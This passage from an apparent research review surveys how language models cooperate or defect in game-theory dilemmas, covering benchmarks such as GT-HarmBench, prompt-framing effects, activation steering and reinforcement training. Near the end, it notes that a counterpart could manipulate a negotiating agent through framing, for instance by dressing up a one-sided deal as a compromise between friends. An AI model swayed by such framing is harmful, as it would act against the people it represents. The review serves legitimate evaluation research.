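Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose with each generation of Google's Flash models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 29% for 2.5 and 57% for 3. A business that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini in the same software would have seen about an eighth as much cooperation.

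Neither trend extends to the newest large models in Affonso's data. GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time and GPT-5.3 only 23%, but the rate rose to 48% with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36%. The Anthropic models in the data come from only two closely spaced generations, and their cooperation rates differ mainly by model size. The small Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger models about 70%.

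*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) reports an equally abrupt change in the centipede game. Two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can either pass or end the game by taking three quarters of the pot and leaving the rest to the other. If the players pass on all six turns, they share the pot equally in one version and get nothing in the other. Backward induction predicts that the first player takes 30 points immediately, although both would get more later on.

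In the equal-split version, GPT-5.1 passed at every turn. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the pot from the third turn on. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been correcting GPT-5.1's tendency to please users, but have no direct evidence. Affonso counts the centipede game as a test of strategic depth, and he found the models much alike on that measure. How similar the models look therefore depends partly on how one groups the games.

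Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since these experiments. With changes this large within a few months, the rates above are a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

### Problems with the human baseline

Affonso tested no people himself. He compares the models' cooperation rates in ten-round games with people's rate in one-shot games, but experienced players cooperate far more in the first round of a ten-round game, as much as 93% of the time in one experiment. The Claude models' perfect opening rounds are therefore less unusual than they look beside the one-shot rate of 37%, and GPT-5 Nano's 2.4% is more unusual.

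The games are not all standard social dilemmas either. In one of the four prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector gets 7 points and two cooperators get 3 each. The pair therefore earns more in total when only one player defects than when both cooperate, and two players who took turns defecting would earn more than two who always cooperated. In another, the totals are equal. Gächter and colleagues excluded such games when they reanalysed the human data.

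The models also faced different co-players. The nine most capable models played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat or one that always defects, and played each combination of game and program once. The other sixteen also played against each other, five times per combination. Most models reciprocate, so their cooperation rates depend partly on their co-players. The co-player had cooperated in the previous round for 72% of Claude Opus 4.6's choices, compared with 50% of Haiku 4.5's.

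The last two columns of the table allow a rough estimate of how much this contributes. If half of its co-players' previous moves had been cooperative, Opus would have cooperated after about 93% of those and 4.5% of the rest, or 49% of the time. The same calculation gives 37% for Haiku, which would shrink the gap between the two from 32 points to 12. That probably corrects too much, because a model that cooperates also gets more cooperation from programs like tit-for-tat. But much of the apparent difference between Anthropic's small and large models may come from differences in their co-players. GPT-5 Nano would still cooperate less than 2% of the time, so its co-players do not explain its place at the bottom.

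The figures for the most capable models are also imprecise because each model played so few games. Gemini 3.1 Pro's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 46%. Affonso planned to repeat the games with cover stories, stated goals and assigned personalities, but did not run these versions at scale. His results therefore describe how models respond to one kind of prompt, which includes an unnamed player and a list of points but no actual situation.

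### Models and people in the same game

A better comparison gives models a game that people have already played. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used the game from a large experiment in which people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. One network had 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and sixteen. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10. Either choice earned nothing against a defector, so defection was only weakly dominant, meaning it was never worse than cooperating and sometimes better. The prompts called the options green and brown and instructed the agents to earn as much as possible.

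Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models, which behaved very differently from one another. They chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation was closest to people's. Llama 4 cooperated 29% of the time in the regular network, compared with 37% for people, and 31% of the time in the irregular network, compared with 41% for people. Its cooperation, like people's, declined early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference in either case. A fairly close match in average cooperation was to be expected, since they had picked the best of nine models by that measure.

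The match was worse for individual players. In the regular network, some people cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever. The standard deviation of their cooperation rates was 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the copies of Llama 4. The copies varied more in the irregular network, but even there, a simulation in which every player tossed the same weighted coin each round matched the spread among people better than Llama 4 did.

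The copies also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. As more of their neighbours cooperated, people became steadily more or less likely to cooperate, depending on whether they had cooperated themselves in the last round. Llama 4 often reacted more sharply, and after defecting in the regular network it reacted in the opposite direction to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the ups and downs of total cooperation more like the human pattern in both networks, but did not correct these reactions.

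If models cooperate about as often as people overall but follow different rules, the resemblance may disappear when circumstances change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested one such change, whether players keep the same partner. In an earlier experiment with 100 rounds, people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed between rounds. We would expect this difference if people cooperate partly because they hope the same partner will return the favour.

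None of the five models reacted this way. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma 7B's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88% when partners changed, and Phi Mini, the only model that cooperated less than people with a fixed partner, rose from 28% to 50%. These are small, old models, and in the version with changing partners they played against an agent without memory, which was not how the people played. Gao and Raffo also told the models that they were human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. The result shows that a model can nearly match people's average cooperation in one condition and still miss the effect of changing that condition, but it does not show how a current model would behave.

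*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons published between 2022 and 2026. Models were mostly fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to the Nash equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, far more than people do. But *Nicer Than Humans* found that in games of 100 rounds, Llama 3 cooperated less than people, although GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cooperated more. GPT-4 also did worse than people at coordination games in which two players have to settle on one of two outcomes but prefer different ones.

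Teo took the effect sizes from abstracts, and two of the studies he lists had no human participants. His explanation also fits his evidence poorly. He proposes that people depart from the textbook solution because their ability to calculate is limited, whereas models reproduce solutions they have read. But the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. A model that cooperates 65% of the time is further from that solution than people are, so it must have learned something else. His explanation works better for guessing games, where models tend to be closer to equilibrium than people are.

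Models can come closer to people when the prompt describes a particular person. Saponara and colleagues compared eight models with 326 people who had played their two versions of the centipede game. Without such descriptions, the models were more predictable than people and usually far from the human pattern. Telling each model how much weight individual participants placed on other people's payoffs reduced the difference from the human choices by an average of 36% in the game that ended in an equal split and 25% in the other. Even so, in the game that could end with nothing, tossing a coin at every turn would have been closer to people than six of the eight models were. The models played without reasoning, and three failed most attempts at a test of whether they understood the rules.

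### How people play against language models

People may also change their behaviour when they know the co-player is a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a review of 138 papers that found people cooperate less with machines than with each other. In one experiment with one-shot games, participants expected an AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

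In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If all players expect the others to aim below the average, and to reason the same way about everyone else, the guesses fall to zero, which is the Nash equilibrium. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Zero was chosen by 4% of them against other students and 15% against the models.

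Of the eleven students who chose zero against the models, six said a model could work out the solution. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number so everyone could share the prize. Both groups overestimated the models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which each guessed 50, so any number below 50 would have won.

All the students played against people first, so some may have guessed lower later because they understood the game better. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which this was most likely, the difference in average guesses shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The game is also not a social dilemma, because the prize is the same whatever the players do. It shows that some people expect models to be clever or cooperative, but it doesn't show whether people would cooperate with them.

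Anwar and Georgalos tested that directly in 2026, when 180 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 and another 54 played against each other. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so even selfish players could benefit from cooperating. People who could not talk to the model cooperated 49% of the time. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point.

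Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 98% of opening rounds, while people did so in 50 to 65%. When cooperation broke down in any of the versions, the person had almost always defected first. The model then punished for longer than people do.

Anwar and Georgalos did not have people play each other without chat, so nobody can tell whether the 49% reflects reluctance to cooperate with a machine. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. People also seemed to use different strategies depending on their partner. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human partner, fitting 40% of players, but it fitted nobody playing with GPT-5.2, where 40% appeared to cooperate whatever the model did. However, the model rarely defected,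 so there were few chances to see whether these people would have retaliated.

The groups were not perfectly matched. Those who chatted with the model were at Lancaster and the others were at Birmingham, and people had 40 seconds to chat with each other but 120 seconds with the model. A difference between the two student populations could explain an 8-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain the 35-point difference that came with a single conversation.

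## One dilemma presented as a story, with payoffs, and as a bare matrix

In the experiments so far, researchers chose a game and gave it to the players. In a real situation, someone first has to decide which game describes it, and that decision can determine what the theory predicts.

### The analyst's choice of game

Suppose two rival states can each limit a new weapon or accelerate its development. A state gets 3 points if both limit the weapon, 5 if only it accelerates, 1 if both accelerate and 0 if only its rival accelerates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because accelerating earns a state 5 points instead of 3 if its rival limits the weapon, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival accelerates.

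If a lead is worth only 2 points, perhaps because it would be brief and expensive, the best reply to a rival that limits is to limit as well, and the game is a stag hunt. If a lead is still worth 5 but mutual acceleration is worth −5 instead of 1, because an unrestrained race would probably end in war, the best reply to a rival that accelerates is to limit, and the game is chicken.

| Game | Both limit | Accelerate alone | Limit alone | Both accelerate | Prediction |
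|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | both accelerate |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | both limit or both accelerate |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 | one accelerates, the other limits |

The games also differ in how a state should respond to news of its rival's intentions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the news makes no difference. In the stag hunt, reassurance helps, because a state should limit if its rival is likely to. In chicken, reassurance is dangerous. If the rival limits with probability *p*, limiting yields 3*p* points on average and accelerating yields 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 5. Accelerating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If each state is more confident than that in the other's restraint, both will accelerate, which is the worst outcome for each.

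Changing one number was enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into either of the other games. Nobody can measure these numbers for a real arms race, so well-informed analysts could disagree about whether a lead is worth more than parity. The players may also see the situation differently from the analyst. Butler (2011) quotes the objection that a game theorist "imposes a particular conceptual scheme on the world".

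*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many games can fit the same AI risk. The researchers had GPT-5.1 review 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI, and choose every game from a list of six that could plausibly describe each one. GPT-5.1 classified 604 entries as involving several parties acting strategically, and matched these to an average of 3.01 games each. The researchers instructed it to be generous, so a stricter rule would have given a lower average. Still, anyone who says an AI risk "is a prisoner's dilemma" is usually making an assumption that needs defending.

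### How GT-HarmBench works

Cobben and colleagues turned these matches into a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for comparing models. For each of the 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game, GPT-5.1 wrote a story of about 300 words from each side's point of view, with payoffs between −10 and 10. The stories could not use game theory terms. GPT-5.1 then graded each scenario on how realistic it was and how clearly it fitted the intended game, and the researchers kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

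These include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. In another 321, the two sides need to pick the same option, and in 141 of those they disagree about which is better. The last 28 involve no conflict and test whether the models understand the task.

A program confirmed that the payoffs in 1,530 scenarios were in the right order for the intended game. Two of the researchers also sorted 30 of the stories into the six games without seeing the payoffs. They agreed with each other on 26, which suggests that readers can recognise the games from the text, though this was a small check. The benchmark depends heavily on GPT-5.1, which chose the games, wrote the stories and graded them.

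In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons, in this case drones that can find and kill people without human confirmation. A rival state faces the same choice. If both accept limits, they keep rough military parity and reduce the chance of accidental escalation. If both accelerate, they enter an expensive and dangerous arms race. A state that accelerates alone gains a decisive edge. The minister's worst outcome is to limit alone and lose regional dominance to the rival. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the minister to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast advised acceleration.

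### How often the models chose the best outcome

Each of 15 models received the two sides' stories separately and recommended an action for each side. Cobben and colleagues then combined the two answers and checked whether the pair produced the highest total payoff available. It did in 61% of cases overall. The rate was 77% in chicken, 57% in stag hunts and 47% in prisoner's dilemmas.

The 47% counts only prisoner's dilemmas in which both recommendations were cooperative, so it is not directly comparable with the cooperation rates given earlier. Both recommendations were to defect in another 32%, and most of the rest were split, so somewhat more than half of the individual recommendations were cooperative. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 recommending cooperation to both sides in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. More capable models were not consistently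 more cooperative. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 77%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The overall figure of 61% depends on the mix of games. If GPT-5.1 had written more of the risks as chicken and fewer as prisoner's dilemmas, the models would probably have scored higher. In chicken, the best outcome also depends on the exact payoffs. In a third of the chicken scenarios, mutual restraint gives the same total as one side backing down, so a small change in the payoffs could make mutual restraint the worse of the two. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs at random without changing their order, scores fell by 8 points on average, entirely because of the chicken scenarios. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the 61% figure.

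The scores also come from games in which both sides consult the same model. With a different model on each side, the average score was 6 points lower, and the most cooperative models' scores fell the most. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas fell by 44 points, because many of its co-players defected.

Defection may not be bad advice here. Given how the minister ranks the outcomes, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. Grok's answer is the standard one for a client with that ranking, while Claude's leaves the client with the worst outcome if the rival accelerates. The benchmark measures whether models recommend what is best for both sides together, but an adviser to only one side might reasonably aim for something else.

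Cobben and colleagues also analysed the written reasoning behind 12,255 decisions by four models. Arguments for maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was not the best, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common when it was. But the two Claude models mostly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas, while the other two, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2, rarely did. The differences in reasoning may therefore reflect how the models write as much as why any one of them cooperates.

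### Adding payoffs and removing the story

Cobben and colleagues also used the same scenarios to test the effect of presentation. In one version, they added the numerical payoffs to the story. In another, they removed the story and gave only the payoffs, with the choices labelled Action A and Action B.

Adding numerical payoffs to the stories cut the share of prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken that ended with the best total payoff by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and raised the share that ended in a Nash equilibrium by 7.7 points. Most of the change came from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, whose share of games with the best total payoff fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more cooperative. The stories already ranked the outcomes in words, so the numbers did not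 change which action was dominant, but they may have made the dominance easier to see or made the prompt look more like an exercise in game theory.

Removing the story had a far larger effect. With bare payoffs, 91% of prisoner's dilemmas ended in mutual defection, compared with 29% when the same 14 models read the stories. The table gives the results for nine of the models.

| Model | Both cooperate, story | Both cooperate, bare payoffs | Both defect, story | Both defect, bare payoffs |
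|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 5% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 27% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% | 65% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Payoffs did not affect how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B played when they came with a story, but the two models almost never reached mutual cooperation when given only the matrix. GPT-4o was the only model to reach it in more than a tenth of the matrix-only games.

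Cooperation collapsed only in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant. Given only a matrix, most models found the dominant action and took it. They did not become more selfish in general. In chicken, the share of games with the best total payoff was 2 points higher on average with bare payoffs than with stories, and Grok's share rose by 38 points. In the stag hunt, both Claude models chose the stag more often with bare payoffs.

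There are at least two explanations for why they did otherwise in the stories. One is that the stories describe harm to patients, voters or civilians, who have no payoffs in the matrix. A model that cares about these people can cooperate in the story and defect in the matrix without contradicting itself, because its utility differs between the two. Another is that a story makes one option sound like what a responsible person would do, and the model picks it for that reason. Prisoner's dilemma stories in which no outsider gets hurt would help distinguish these explanations.

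Claude Opus 4.5 defected in practically all of Cobben and colleagues' bare one-shot dilemmas, which is evidence against Affonso's suggestion that Claude values cooperation for its own sake. He based that suggestion on Claude's play in the last of ten rounds, when Opus 4.5 was one of the models that still cooperated. If it valued cooperation in general, it would have cooperated in the one-shot dilemmas too. Loyalty to a co-player who has already cooperated, or a failure to apply backward induction, fits both results better.

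### Messages, contracts and mediators in the prompt

Cobben and colleagues then tried to improve the outcomes with five cooperation mechanisms, describing each in a sentence or two at the end of the story. Without any mechanism, the six models they tested had reached the best outcome 62% of the time.

| Mechanism | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it intends to cooperate |
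| Contract | The other side has signed a binding agreement to cooperate |
| Mediator | A respected, independent mediator recommends that you cooperate |
| Penalties | Both sides have signed a contract, and you will pay a penalty if you do not cooperate |
| Payments | The other side will pay you if you cooperate |

All five helped on average, but the gains ranged from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. The mediator's gain is probably weak evidence about mediation itself, because the added text described an expert recommending the action the benchmark would score as correct. Any model that tends to follow advice would do well.

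Messages and contracts backfired in chicken. The share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. We would expect this from the arms race with a payoff of −5, because both sides received the same assurance.

A real contract would have prevented these crashes, because whoever signed it would have had to swerve. In the experiment, each model read that the other side had signed, but not that it had signed anything itself. This setup also helps explain why contracts had so little effect overall. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows that the other must cooperate still earns more by defecting. Penalties and payments change the model's own incentives, so they are a better test of whether an agreement can make cooperation worthwhile.

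### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Presentation also affects whether people cooperate. In the best-known demonstration, *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Half of the players heard a name that suggested the stock market, such as the Wall Street Game, and the other half heard one like the Community Game. According to a blog post about the study, *Paper – The name of the game* (2012), first-round cooperation was higher under the community name by 30 to 40 percentage points or more.

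People who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, tried and failed to predict who would cooperate. They also expected the name to matter much less than it did, by about 15 to 20 points.

The game's name might change what players want, or it might change what they expect from each other. People cooperate more when they expect their partner to, and a friendly name can lead both players to expect cooperation. The evidence mostly favours the explanation based on expectations. In one experiment, the effect of the name disappeared when only one of the two players could choose, and when one player moved after seeing the other's choice.

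The effect can also reverse. *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024) studied a game in which one player contributes first and others follow. Contributions were lowest when the game had the community name and its players were called first and second movers, mainly because those who went first gave less. In an earlier version, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), average contributions were higher under the Wall Street name, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for players' beliefs. *Accounting for Preferences and Beliefs in Social Framing Effects* reports mixed framing effects in public goods games and finds that preferences and beliefs both predict cooperation.

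A word can also have different associations in different places. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) describes an experiment by Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues in which using the German word for community, *Gemeinschaft*, raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Germany, where the word has negative historical associations.

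Eriksson and Strimling's own experiments suggest that leaving out the label doesn't remove the problem. They described an unnamed public goods game to 193 people, and 61% said it clearly reminded them of teamwork. Those people said they would give an average of 56 of their 100 units, compared with 45 for the rest. Another 90 people read about the same game under a name, and said they would give 57 units in "The Teamwork Game" and 41 in "The Paying Taxes Game". The choices in both studies were hypothetical, but they show that people given a neutral description may supply their own story. A language model may likewise associate a bare matrix with game theory courses, in which case its choices would not show how it behaves with no framing at all.

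### Small changes of wording in language models

Whether a language model cooperates can depend on what the actions are called. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of a model play each other for 50 rounds. Three large models from 2024 cooperated in every round when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect and they had to answer immediately, even though they were told in the prompt that mutual defection was the equilibrium. They still did so when the game's name was removed or the payoffs were rescaled, but not when the actions had neutral labels. Asking the models to reason first also made them defect more, and Llama-3-70B then defected almost every time.

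Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the cause inside a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which usually defected. They estimated which action was more likely after each of its 32 layers of computation. Defection was more likely for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, before the final layer cut it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B, the final layer cut it only to 82%. The researchers could also move the small model from certain defection to near-certain cooperation by adjusting its internal activity in one direction. If a model cooperates because of the word "Cooperate", there is little reason to expect it to cooperate in a negotiation where nobody uses the word.

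The social setting can matter just as much. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, placed four games in five settings, including a business meeting and a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, compare those two settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business meeting but cooperated 99% of the time among friends. LLaMa-2's cooperation rate rose from 3% to 91%, and GPT-3.5's from 9% to 32%.

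*Same Game, Different Story* appeared in July 2026 as a new benchmark, but it involved no new tests of models. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the cooperation rates off Lorè and Heydari's published charts, then shrank the differences by 30% as a precaution. Their headline result is that the friendly setting raises cooperation by 31 percentage points across the four games. Without the reduction, it would be 44 points. Both figures describe three models from 2023. Using only two of the five settings may also exaggerate how unstable GPT-4 was, since Lorè and Heydari concluded that its choices generally depended more on a game's structure than on its setting.

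Tests of newer models suggest that other parts of the prompt may matter more than the description of the game. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of four models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Rewriting the game in terms of morality or risk changed cooperation by at most 3 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing the format of a model's persona, a short description of the character it should play, had a much larger effect on most of the models. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with a plain version of a persona and 23% with a more descriptive version of the same one. Across persona formats, cooperation varied by up to 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 8 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

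Even the units used for payoffs can affect cooperation, although multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change any player's best choices. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five models in five languages at ten scales, with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. When no number in the game was above 1, all five models cooperated more under the instruction "You are selfish" than under "You are cooperative", which is hard to explain as a preference for any outcome. Some of the differences between languages may come from a flaw in the prompts, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward.

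A change of wording can also affect how well a model understands the rules. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), 82 models answered a question about a vote in which everyone chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if they are in the minority. The models chose B in 4% of trials when told that choosing A guarantees survival. They chose B in 69% of trials when told instead that everyone would survive if most people chose B, and that those who chose B would die if most chose A.

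Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, so this is not a social dilemma. Their second wording also doesn't state that A is always safe, and many of the models, which had to reply with a single letter, may not have worked that out. The result shows that wording can reverse an answer, but it is weak evidence that a friendlier description makes models more willing to cooperate.

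### Predicting behaviour in deployment

Deployed agents mostly read emails, documents and instructions, and seldom see a payoff matrix, so the story is probably the best guide to how a purchasing assistant or a policy adviser would behave. The bare matrix is more relevant to an agent that bids or trades with a numerical target, and the story with payoffs is more relevant to one that works from a report and a spreadsheet.

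The bare prisoner's dilemma is a particularly poor guide to differences between models. It ranks GPT-4o first and shows no difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which gave opposite advice in nearly all the stories. A company using it to choose an adviser would learn almost nothing about what those two recommend when the stakes are described in words.

The stories in GT-HarmBench still leave out much of what an agent would face. They list all four outcomes and identify the best one, whereas a real agent would have to notice that it was in a dilemma. They also lack the instructions a company would give, such as a persona or an order to cut costs, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that these could outweigh the description of the dilemma. In a negotiation, the other party writes part of what the agent reads, and Lorè and Heydari warn that clever framing could manipulate models.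 A seller might, for example, present a one-sided deal as a compromise between friends.

A more useful test would reword the agent's actual instructions and typical messages in several ways, and report the range of cooperation rates along with the average. If the range is 23% to 98%, the average is a poor predictor of what the agent will do next.

It would also have to let the agent act. The models in GT-HarmBench only advise somebody else, and Cobben and colleagues leave testing agents that make the decision themselves to future work. Claude Opus 4.5 told the minister to limit autonomous weapons, but that doesn't establish that it would limit them if it were running the weapons programme.

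## Training language models to maximise their own payoff

In the experiments so far, researchers varied what finished models read. A developer can also keep training a model by having it play a game and reinforcing the moves that earn it more points. This gives the model the goal that game theory assumes, so it should defect in a one-shot dilemma. In a repeated game, the outcome depends on which equilibrium the training reaches.

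*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) reports the most complete test with language models. It builds on three decades of work with much smaller learners, most of which ended up defecting.

### Why independent learners drift towards defection

In the simplest form of training, each player improves its own behaviour as if the other player's were fixed. This assumption is wrong because the other player is learning too.

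In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player who cooperates with probability *p* can expect 1 − *p* + 2*q* points against a player who cooperates with probability *q*. If both probabilities start at 0.5, each player expects 1.5 points. Lowering *p* to 0.4 would raise the first player's expected score to 1.6 if *q* stayed at 0.5, so its training lowers *p*. The second player's training lowers *q* for the same reason. With both probabilities at 0.4, each player expects only 1.4 points. Each would still gain by lowering its own probability alone, so training continues and both scores fall until both players always defect and get 1 point each.

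Repetition can change this, because cooperating now may lead the co-player to cooperate in the next round. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability *a* after the learner cooperates and *b* after the learner defects. Compared with defecting, cooperating gives the learner 1 point less now and 2(*a* − *b*) points more on average in the next round. If a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, cooperating is better for the learner only when *a* − *b* is above about 0.56.

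A small network with random initial weights hardly reacts to the other player's last move. For its co-player, *a* − *b* is then close to zero, so defecting gives the higher payoff. Once both players always defect, neither can gain by cooperating, so further training leaves them defecting.

A language model may already reciprocate enough when training begins that its co-player gains more by cooperating than by defecting, but this depends on the model. In Affonso's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocated far more reliably than the threshold of 0.56 requires, while Llama 3.3 70B was slightly more likely to cooperate after its co-player defected than after it cooperated.

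### From Q-learning to opponent shaping

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) applied Q-learning to the repeated game. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. At the time, most reinforcement learning research involved a single agent or agents that shared a goal. Piche and colleagues cite this work as early evidence that small learners tend to end up defecting every time.

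Agents trained to maximise their own payoff do not always learn to defect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can converge on a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Always defecting is also a fixed point of the learning process. This kind of cooperation can be unwelcome, such as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high.

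*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) replaced payoff tables with simple video games, in which cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single choice. In one game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey. A wolf can catch the prey alone, but both earn more if the other is close by when it is caught. How cooperatively the wolves learned to hunt depended on the size of that bonus and on how close they had to be. The researchers calculated the payoffs of the learned strategies and found that different settings of the game produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken.

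*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method that corrects the mistaken assumption that the other player's strategy is fixed. An ordinary learner improves its payoff against the other player's current strategy. A LOLA learner improves its payoff against the strategy the other player will have after its next learning step, and accounts for its own influence on that step. This doesn't help in the one-shot game, because the other player's next step is towards defection whatever the learner does. In the repeated game, a player who cooperates only with cooperators makes cooperation profitable, so the other player learns to cooperate. Ordinary learners defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat.

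Researchers call this approach opponent shaping. LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each learner updates as if it could shape the other without being shaped in return. The computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so it can't be used for language models with billions of them.

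### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues trained openly available Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of the same model played each other in ten-round games. The training compared several plays of the same game and reinforced moves that led to an above-average score for the player who made them.

The first game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5. The prompt labelled the actions A and B and did not name the game, so a model could not simply rely on training text about it.

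In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both can see all the values. They submit their claims at the same time. If they claim more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. Both do best over time if each item goes to whoever values it more.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Each player receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Neither can see the other's hand, so each sends one message before making a claim. After the round, both hands and both claims become public.

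If the players tell the truth and give all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand, that player gets 100 points and the other gets none. The winning hand passes between the players from round to round, so each averages 50. A player with the losing hand can instead claim all ten coins and end up with five. It then gets 5 points, and the other player gets 50 instead of 100. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5.

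In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models scored above the level of mutual defection at first, then fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy play would, then fell to that level, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they described their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins.

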